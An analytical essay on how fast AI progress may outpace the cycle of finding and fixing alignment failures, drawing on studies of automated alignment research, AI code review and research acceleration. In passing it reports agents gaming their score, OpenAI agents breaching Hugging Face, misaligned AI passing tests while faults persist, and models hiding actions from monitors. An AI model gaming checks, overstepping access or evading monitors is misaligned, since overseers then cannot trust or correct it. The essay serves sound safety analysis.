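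*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach on a larger scale to ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and read one another's results. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained models on several tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the models' general abilities.

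The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence than high scores on the original tests alone, which the agents might have reached by exploiting quirks of those tests.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so, and 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea passed the check on general abilities and achieved any improvement.

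Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because the agents could see results and revise their ideas many times, while the people could not. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which somewhat inflates it. In its own summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. The agents' method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

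So the study shows that agents can improve a fix through rapid trial and error, but not how much faster they are than people who can also iterate on the same equipment. Measuring that would require giving human teams the same processors, tests and 48 hours. The April experiment came closer because its human researchers revised their methods, but there were only two of them.

The study is more informative about cycle time. Five agents that submit 150 methods complete about 30 rounds each, or one every hour and a half. Rounds are this short because half an hour of training is enough to show whether a method works. If that took a week-long run, 30 rounds would take about seven months. Extra agents could try more ideas in each round, but each round would still have to wait for the previous round's results. Chen and colleagues expect this delay for failures that appear only when an AI works on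 its own for days, and worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

The 48 hours also exclude much of the work that a real correction requires. People had already recognized the ten failures and built tests for them, and Chen and colleagues checked those tests before the agents started. When a developer discovers a new kind of misbehavior, somebody has to build and check tests for it first.

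In another part of the study, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, they closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The score came from Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke misbehavior, which the agents were also optimizing for. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment makes it plausible that a developer could find a fix for a large model in days, but it doesn't show that the resulting model would be safe to release.

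### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies have more experience with how speeding up the first part of a process with AI affects the later parts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect.

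The company reached the goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that the tools raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

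Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. On these figures, the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

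Pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer from first human review to approval or closure than others of similar size by the same author. AI authorship may not be the cause, because the company decided which pull requests to label, and those may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. If safety fixes had the same delay, and review took one of the two slow weeks in the six-week example, the faster cycle would take 2.6 weeks instead of 2.4.

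A queue can add much more delay than that. Reviewers who can check ten fixes a week keep up when they receive eight. If AI doubles the researchers' output to 16, the backlog grows by six a week. After ten weeks, 60 fixes are waiting and a new one has to wait six weeks, as long as the whole cycle used to take. Faster research then makes correction slower, unless somebody picks out the urgent fixes or the reviewers lower their standards.

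The company avoided such a backlog mostly by automating review. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures miss defects that take longer to surface, and a business can usually repair a software bug after customers complain. The company also had generous AI budgets and a lot of new code, and the gains in its older code were small. The study is good evidence that review becomes the bottleneck when code is easier to write, but little evidence of how well automated reviewers would judge a fix for deceptive behavior.

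Anthropic similarly concluded from its April experiment that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, as AI makes ideas easy to generate. Its agents had tried to game their score. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer, which was usually right. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They could do this because the task had an objective measure of success and they understood the methods.

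Many alignment questions have no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on them could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. In the six-week example, replacing a week of human review with an hour of automated review would cut the minimum cycle from two weeks to about one. But if the automated reviewer missed the same errors as the automated researchers, the developer would complete twice as many cycles and might still not have a single fix that worked.

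## Smooth but compressed progress: how much room for correction is left?

In a compressed takeoff, AI passes through every intermediate level of capability, but in months instead of years or decades. Tom Davidson argued in 2023 that we should expect this kind of takeoff. His essay *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, answers Scott Alexander, who had taken comfort in the steady progress from one GPT model to the next. Alexander imagined AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s and AI that could destroy the world in the 2040s. Davidson agreed that progress had been continuous and fairly predictable, and he didn't particularly expect the trend to break. But he thought AI would go from matching human experts to being able to easily overpower humanity in less than a year.

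### From one trained model to millions of researchers

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it. A company that has just finished training one therefore has enough chips to run a huge number of copies. Davidson illustrated this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Training it took an estimated 3 × 10^25 operations, and he assumed this lasted four months, which comes to about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 10^12 operations, so the same chips could produce

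(3 × 10^18) / 10^12 = 3 million tokens per second.

That is enough for 300,000 tasks at once, at ten tokens per second each.

The number of tasks that the training chips can run grows with the size of the model. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training would then take 100 times as much computation, but producing a token would take only ten times as much, so the training chips could run ten times as many tasks. On these assumptions, he estimated about 3 million tasks for a future GPT-5 and 30 million for a GPT-6.

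He then supposed that this GPT-6 was as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, in the sense that each token was worth a tenth of a second of the researcher's thought. If OpenAI had 300 people working on capabilities, it could add the equivalent of 30 million more, a 100,000-fold increase. It could also run fewer, faster AIs, such as 100,000 that each think 100 times as fast as a person.

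Davidson's best guess was that such a workforce would take AI from expert level to overwhelming in under a year. None of this requires a jump. Weaker AIs would already have sped up research, and each new system could be only slightly better than the last. (Davidson added that companies could choose not to use AI this way, but would find it tempting.)

OpenAI has released a GPT-5 and a GPT-6 since Davidson made this argument, and neither has replaced the company's researchers. OpenAI reports that its agents completed an estimated 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13 percent in March, and that people remain central to the work. Davidson used the model names as placeholders for two further increases in scale and didn't say when they would come. His point about the cost of training and running a model doesn't depend on the names.

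The weakest step in the argument is from a vast AI workforce to a very fast takeoff. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research applies here, and the AIs would also need chips for their experiments. Davidson calculates how many AI researchers could run if every training chip were used for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A company that kept to this split would have far fewer AI researchers than Davidson calculates, though they would still far outnumber its human researchers.

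If Davidson is right that a year would separate expert-level AI from AI that could overpower everyone, researchers with a six-week cycle would complete fewer than nine rounds of correction in that time.

### A century in a decade

People would have to do more in that time than fix models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running it improves about tenfold, so the number of AIs that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Once AIs do about as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow almost as fast as the number of AIs.

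"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. People land on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

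MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a version in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to a compressed takeoff, because AI can speed up research much more than it can speed up elections, court cases or a person's ability to absorb bad news.

Suppose a government needs three months to consult experts and the public on a safety rule. If progress is ten times as fast, the rule takes effect after two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate, and it may govern systems that nobody uses any more. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very capable AI advisers could help, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. They also expect some of the hardest decisions to come before an aligned superintelligence exists to advise on them. They recommend preparing now, for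 example by building AI tools for decision-making and removing bureaucratic obstacles to their use in government.

People can only decide in advance about situations they can foresee. Smooth progress helps, since officials can write rules for the abilities that the trend suggests AI will have next year. A rule can also name a test score at which a developer must stop, so nobody has to call a meeting when a model reaches it. But someone still has to decide what to do about failures that no rule covers, and if progress were ten times faster, these would come up ten times as often.

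### Measuring progress against safety work

Google DeepMind proposes to deal with the shortage of time by having AI do safety work as well. Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could leave people very little calendar time to notice and react to problems. They argue that what looks like a jump in calendar time would look closer to the trend if measured against the amount of thinking that went into analyzing and preparing for it.

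For example, suppose capability rises by 10 points in a year while 100 people work on safety. That is 10 researcher-years of safety work per point. If capability later rises by 10 points in five weeks, the same 100 people supply less than 1 researcher-year per point. But if AI does the work of another 940 people during those weeks, the ratio returns to 10.

Shah and colleagues expect AI to begin as an assistant to safety researchers, then take over increasingly complex tasks, and finally do the vast majority of the thinking. They describe the transition as a period of higher risk, in which people must make decisions quickly and need efficient ways to verify the AI's work.

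This answer assumes that people can trust the AI that does the safety work. A misaligned AI could supply fixes that pass every test but leave the fault in place. Shah and colleagues plan to treat AI systems as potentially untrustworthy insiders, with monitoring and limited access. These precautions can stop an AI from copying itself to another computer, but they are less useful against research that is subtly wrong. More work from an untrustworthy AI can even make things worse, because people will rely on it.

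Even trustworthy AI makes mistakes, so someone has to check its results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses "operational closure" to mean the share of AI's potential contribution that survives evaluation and reaches the next system. The paper applies this to AI research in general, but it fits safety work well. If AI proposes 50 times as many fixes as people did, but the share that passes checking is a tenth as large, developers get five times as many working fixes.

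Companies must also assign enough of the new labor to safety. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 in safety and 900 in capabilities. It adds AIs that do the work of 9,000 more researchers, but assigns only 200 researchers' worth of that labor to safety. Safety labor triples, while capability labor grows nearly elevenfold, to 9,700.

OpenAI has moved in the right direction. From January to September 2026, the number of workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. But workweeks measure human effort, not the division of computing power between safety and capability, which will matter more as agents do more of the research.

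Even if all this goes well, the safety work has to be finished in time. Ten researcher-years per point is not enough if half the work must wait for an experiment that ends after the next model is released. Shah and colleagues' comparison counts labor, so it can look on trend even when there is time for far fewer rounds of correction.

### The speed-up ratio

The number of research cycles per doubling, N, shows what happens to the rounds. If capability progress becomes c times as fast, the doubling time shrinks by a factor of c. If correction becomes a times as fast, the cycle time shrinks by a factor of a. Therefore

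new N = old N × (a / c).

In the earlier example, tenfold faster research shortened a six-week cycle to 2.4 weeks, because training and review still took two weeks. Correction became 2.5 times as fast. If the same AI makes capability progress ten times as fast, a four-month doubling takes about 12 days, and

new N = 2.9 × (2.5 / 10) ≈ 0.7.

The best systems used to become 27 percent more capable while researchers worked on a fix. Now they become 2.6 times as capable before a fix is ready, even though the fix takes less than half as long. The researchers would be falling behind even as they saw their own work speed up.

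The time available for noticing failures shrinks even more. In the simple control model from the discussion of feedback latency, correction becomes impossible once the total delay exceeds 1.44 doubling times. With a 12-day doubling, that limit is 17.6 days. The 2.4-week cycle takes 16.8 days, which leaves about 18 hours to notice each failure. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach. This suggests that in a compressed takeoff, a developer gains little by speeding up research on fixes without also speeding up detection.

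Not every bottleneck lowers N. If new models and tested fixes both wait for the same training runs, slow training delays both equally. A bottleneck does harm when it delays alignment but not capability. Suppose a capability improvement takes five weeks of research and one of training, while a correction takes four weeks of research, one of training and one of human review. Suppose also that the doubling time is proportional to the time each capability improvement takes.

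| What becomes ten times as fast | Capability improvement | Correction cycle | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 2.9 |
| Research | 1.5 weeks | 2.4 weeks | 1.8 |
| Research and training | 0.6 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 1.2 |
| Research, training and review | 0.6 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 2.9 |

Faster training shortens the correction cycle from 2.4 weeks to 1.5, but N falls from 1.8 to 1.2 because slow training had been holding back capability more than correction. With faster training, the delay from human review matters more. Making review ten times faster restores the original N. A developer who wants to keep N high should therefore start by shortening the delays that affect only alignment, such as human judgment of an AI's motives, tests that take months of real use, and approval by outside bodies.

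Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data, and computing power (for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training) as possible bottlenecks for AI research. A shortage of data for larger models would probably raise N, since it delays new systems more than it delays fixes to existing ones. A shortage of chips for experiments affects both capability and alignment research, but a company decides which teams get the chips. If capability teams come first, the shortage becomes a bottleneck only for alignment.

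AI may also speed up capability research more than alignment research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, without improving as much at broader work. A computer can score much of capability research within hours, as it can work on known jailbreaks, but it can't do this for the search for hidden goals. The ratio a/c may therefore be close to 1 for jailbreaks and much lower for deception.

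### How much AI speeds up AI research in late 2026

The best evidence on c comes from Anthropic. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reported no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. Two months later, METR published the results of its investigation inside the company. METR's central estimate, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this very uncertain and would not rule out 1.3 or 3 times. The system card for Haiku 5.5, which came after the one for Opus 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

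METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times. Most of this comes from people using AI as an assistant, although METR sees signs that fully autonomous AI will soon contribute more.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The benchmark index behind it covers easily verified tasks, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

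Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it is hard to tell by how much.

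Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR treats this as very weak evidence. Even if the polls were accurate, they would be compatible with METR's estimate, because speeding up 55 percent of the work twelvefold and leaving the rest unchanged only doubles the overall pace.

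To keep up with the acceleration METR estimates, a team that previously had a six-week correction cycle would need to shorten it to 4.6 weeks at the low end of the range, three weeks at the central estimate and two weeks at the high end. Two weeks is also the minimum in the earlier example, where training and review don't speed up at all. Keeping up with a threefold acceleration would therefore require all the time that faster research could save, however good the AI researchers became. METR did not estimate the speed-up of alignment research at Anthropic, so nobody outside the company can say whether N has fallen there.

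Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) summarizes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be on course to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If METR is right, a threshold meant to give people time to prepare may have been crossed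 months before anyone acknowledged it.

### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

A doubled pace doesn't mean that Davidson's explosive year has begun. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or training computation. In their basic model of the process, the condition is

E₁ + E₂ × E₃ > 1,

where every E is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. E₁ describes how existing algorithms affect the discovery of new improvements. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. E₂ describes how much more capable AI speeds up the discovery of improvements, and E₃ how much better algorithms raise AI's capability. If E₁ is 0.4, for example, the loop through AI (E₂ × E₃) must contribute more than 0.6.

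From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 percent, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. This suggests the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the effect has been getting stronger. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

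Research on other software gives no clearer answer. Shah and colleagues discuss estimates by Erdil and others of the returns to software research. A value above 1 would allow a runaway acceleration without more chips. In computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant.

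Burtsev's model explains why the pace alone can't settle the matter. He defines a reproduction number,

R = χa / σ,

where a is now the gain in research productivity from more capable AI, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system, and σ measures how fast further progress becomes harder. Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3 percent, half of that gain survives, and the same improvement makes further research 1 percent harder. R is then 1.5, and the effects of improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Below 1 they die out. More people and chips can make progress fast when R is below 1, and progress can look ordinary for a while after R has risen above it.

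In this model, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle, however much research a company does in the meantime. If a gain takes six months to feed back through a better AI, researchers who need six weeks for each round of correction can complete about four rounds in that time. If the gain feeds back in six weeks, they can complete only one. A shorter interval between an AI's contribution to research and the arrival of the successor it helped build is therefore a warning sign that there is less time for correction.

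Evidence from one company may also understate the danger, because researchers publish, change jobs and use one another's tools, so improvements at one company help others. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7, and improvements at each help the other with a strength of 0.4. In Burtsev's calculation for connected companies, their combined R is 1.1, so progress becomes self-sustaining even though neither company could sustain it alone.

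METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the investigation. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion, but adds that the estimates could be wrong, progress could run into bottlenecks, or companies could stop. These extrapolations assume the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues find too weak at present.

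### Will AI labor arrive before people lose control?

People who hope that AI will solve alignment in a compressed takeoff need the useful AI to come before the uncontrollable one. Davidson's figures give them some reason for optimism, since 1 percent of his 30 million AI researchers would do 25,000 researcher-years of safety work in a month. Soares's toy model needs only 1,000, but some of that work comes in 25-year chunks that can't be split among researchers. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could finish such a chunk in three months, well within Davidson's year, but one that thinks only ten times as fast would finish too late. The outcome therefore depends more on how fast the AIs think, and whether they can do such work at all, than on how many there are.

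An old argument for pessimism comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Shah and colleagues quote. In 1959 he guessed that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, and that there would then be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many extremely good ones. If so, abundant machine labor would arrive at almost the same time as the danger it is supposed to remove.

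Smooth progress makes this less likely, because somewhat useful AIs come first. But AI could still acquire dangerous skills before it becomes good at alignment research, since skills with a clear measure of success, such as hacking, are easier to train. The events of 2026 fit this worry, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July but still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours in October.

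Optimists can point to the same year. The breach was a serious failure of control, but OpenAI contained it and then had real misbehavior to study. By August, Anthropic's automated researchers had found training methods that reduced ten known alignment failures. So AI was already doing useful safety work while people could still switch it off. But it worked on failures that people had identified and could measure, which excludes the deception that pessimists fear most. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. That gives people more time, but it probably also means that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to alignment.

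The disagreement is largely about the interval in which AI is good enough to do alignment research but still too weak to escape control. If progress is smooth, this interval probably exists, though training could produce the dangerous skills first. If progress is also compressed, the interval is short. In three months, researchers with a six-week cycle would complete two rounds with the help of such an AI, and researchers with a 2.4-week cycle would complete five. Preparation could therefore matter a great deal, because developers who already have reliable tests and a way to check the AI's research can spend the first week fixing faults instead of deciding what to measure.

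### How a fast smooth takeoff differs from a jump

For the people who have to correct mistakes, a takeoff that lasts a few months is very different from a jump, even though the two may look alike to someone reading the news.

| | Fast and smooth | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Last week's AI can monitor this week's, because the gap between them is small. | The best trusted monitor is far weaker than the system it watches. |
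| Existing tests and fixes | They probably work on the next system, but go out of date within weeks. | They may not work at all. |
| Warning signs | Milder failures probably come first, and may go unread. | The first serious failure may come from a system too capable to correct. |
| Slowing down | Developers can stop at an intermediate level. | They have to stop before the jump, without knowing where it is. |
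| Most useful preparation | Automatic tests, fast monitoring and rules agreed in advance | Safeguards that work the first time on a much stronger system |

A chain of AIs in which each supervises the next is possible only if progress is smooth, but every handover also has to preserve alignment. If capability grows 100-fold in steps of 25 percent, there are about 21 handovers. If each independently has a 98 percent chance of preserving alignment, the whole chain succeeds about 65 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance at each handover, that rises to 81 percent. In a compressed takeoff, people may have only a few days to check each handover, so they need to have tested the method on earlier generations, when there was time to find out why it failed.

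Smoothness also makes a partial slowdown useful. In the example where N fell to 0.7, capability doubled every 12 days and a correction took 2.4 weeks. If developers slowed progress to one doubling every seven weeks, N would return to its earlier value of 2.9 rounds per doubling. Progress would still be about two and a half times as fast as with the original four-month doubling.

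## Extra calendar time: quiet years, pauses and the jumps that may follow

A slowdown adds calendar time, but a slow, jumpy takeoff already has plenty of it. Suppose AI hardly improves for ten years, and then somebody trains a system about nine times as capable as any before it. In another world, developers make the same gain in one year, through ten successive improvements of 25 percent each (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3). Researchers in both worlds have a six-week correction cycle.

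Suppose also that each step brings one dangerous fault that weaker systems don't have. In the busy year, a new system arrives every 5.2 weeks. The first new fault appears almost 47 weeks before the tenth system arrives, which leaves time for seven full rounds. The eighth fault leaves time for one round and the ninth for none. In the quiet world, all ten faults appear on the same day.

| | Ten quiet years, then a jump | Ten steps in one year |
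|---|---|---|
| Full rounds before the strongest system arrives | 86 | 8 |
| New faults that appear before then | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New faults that get at least one full round | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Chance of fixing a rare fault that all the systems share, at 1 percent per round | 58% | 8% |

Quiet years help most with faults that current systems share with later ones. If a chatbot leaks private data from its training set, its successors may well do the same, and 86 rounds give researchers a good chance of fixing the problem. But some faults require an ability that weak systems lack. For example, a model can't hide its actions from a monitor until it can work out that there is one. If most of the danger comes with new abilities, the busy year gives more relevant evidence, although researchers have to use it quickly.

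Ten quiet years are far better for theory and institutions than the busy year. They are long enough for two consecutive doctorates, or for a legislature to pass a law, see it fail and replace it. They would also cover 40 percent of one of Soares's 25-year chunks of research, compared with 4 percent for the busy year. However, institutions mostly react to events, and quiet years give them little to react to. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that regulation is often responsive. A government safety institute that has found nothing alarming for eight years may have trouble keeping its budget.

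### A method that shows little until it works

The years before a jump may not feel quiet. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different method that learns more like the human brain. Until that method works, it may get little attention while LLMs fill the news. Byrnes guesses that once it does anything impressive that LLMs can't, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

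If the work divided perfectly, 260 researchers would finish 30 person-years in six weeks, the length of one correction cycle. Ten thousand AI researchers would need about a day. Real research doesn't divide that well, but even if the work took ten times as long, there would be little time to study the new system.

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that most of the work is in getting a system that starts from scratch to be useful at all. He compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. In his account, getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

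If he is right, most of the earlier rounds of correction will have tested the wrong kind of system. LLMs pick up human habits by imitating human text. A fix such as adding disguised requests to the training data relies on this imitation, so it may not work on a system that learns mainly from its own attempts.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects a new method to arrive more gradually. People would first have a weaker version, which they could combine with LLMs, so its effects would partly merge into existing trends. Early versions would also use computation inefficiently. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research in a huge data center more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

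In Go, one version of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of its training. But Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the range of human skill. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

A participant in the same discussion argued that because evolution works by small improvements, the brain's method must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Another replied that although engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. That reply seems right, so a copy of a design could start working suddenly even if the design evolved gradually.

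Greenblatt's case is strongest if half-finished versions can earn money, because companies would then use them and everyone could learn from the results. Byrnes doubts that useful half-finished versions will exist. Progress in LLMs can't settle their disagreement, which is about a method that nobody has yet made to work.

### Faults that time does not reveal

Wentworth doubts that even a slow, smooth takeoff would help much, and gives the example of portable air conditioners. Many models heat air from the room and blow it out of the window through a single hose, so warm outdoor air seeps in through gaps elsewhere and undoes part of the cooling. Models with a second hose avoid this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. In 2022 Wentworth found that single-hose models still had excellent ratings on Amazon. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and don't connect the machine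 with the warm air coming in elsewhere. Years of sales and reviews had not removed the flaw, and he expects extra years with AI to do as little about faults that people don't know how to notice.

Someone who understands the physics can find the flaw without reading reviews. Since 2016 the US Department of Energy has had a test for portable air conditioners that accounts for the incoming warm air. This fits Wentworth's broader view, because the testers knew from theory what to measure.

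A commenter replied that the case for extra time needs much less than Wentworth supposed, only some probability that more time would let people find the last remaining fatal fault. Wentworth answered that it would be a miracle if enough trial and error could reveal every fatal fault.

The more fatal faults a system has, the less likely experiments are to reveal them all. Suppose it has five, and each has a 50 percent chance of ever showing up in experiments. The chance that all five show up is only 3 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of seeing all five rises to 59 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that every fault can be found, and that in that case an extra year would raise the chance of finding them all from 40 to 60 percent. The year would then lower the overall risk by two percentage points. Many people would think that worth a long delay, but it is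 also small enough for Wentworth to say that researchers should put their effort elsewhere.

Wentworth says that the value of extra time soon levels off for finding problems by trial and error, but that time still helps people build mathematical tools for looking inside a system. He also thinks experiments with weak AI add little to such theory, since the world already contains other goal-directed systems to study. On this view, ten quiet years are much better than one busy year, because theorists need time more than stronger systems.

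Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky blurs two claims about trial and error. One is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. The other is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first but rejects the second. Apollo 11 had to land on the Moon and return on the first attempt, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometers of the surface and practiced almost everything else.

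Christiano sees a different difficulty. Reality doesn't force anyone to solve alignment before building AGI, and it doesn't say clearly which experiments resemble the real case. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science. (Another researcher in the discussion doubts that there will be one identifiable critical try at all.)

Researchers can also practise finding faults that have not yet appeared in real use. They might train a small model to deceive its overseers, then see whether a colleague who doesn't know how they did it can detect the deception. Because they planted the fault themselves, they can check the colleague's answer. Ten quiet years would allow many such exercises, but only on models far weaker than the one that eventually arrives, and only with faults that somebody had thought to plant.

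### Is time during takeoff worth more than time before it?

The quiet years are those before takeoff. "Short timelines" sets out an argument that time during takeoff is more valuable, so people should be willing to give up some of the quiet years for a longer takeoff. Safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems, governments could react to events, and the public could learn by experience how to live with AI.

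We can write the trade as a condition. Bringing takeoff forward pays if

v × (months gained during takeoff) > months lost before it,

where v is the value of a month during takeoff relative to a month before it. A pause makes the opposite trade. One commenter guessed that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress, so a six-month pause would cost roughly three months later, as hardware would keep improving in the meantime. The pause is then worthwhile only if v is below 2. Another commenter put v at about 10 for alignment research, in which case the three lost months would be worth 30 months of the earlier kind.

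Bringing takeoff forward makes sense only if early development also makes takeoff slower. The essay gives several reasons why it might. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all Western and most openly concerned about safety, so they might coordinate more easily than a larger group would later. There was also probably less compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that nobody has yet used to train a frontier model. The essay concedes that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still.

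One commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter made up probabilities for two worlds. In the first, the technology forces a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives a 25 percent chance of survival and restraint gives 3 percent. Nearly all of this difference comes from the guess that acceleration makes survival ten times as likely in the second world, and nobody has offered evidence for that guess.

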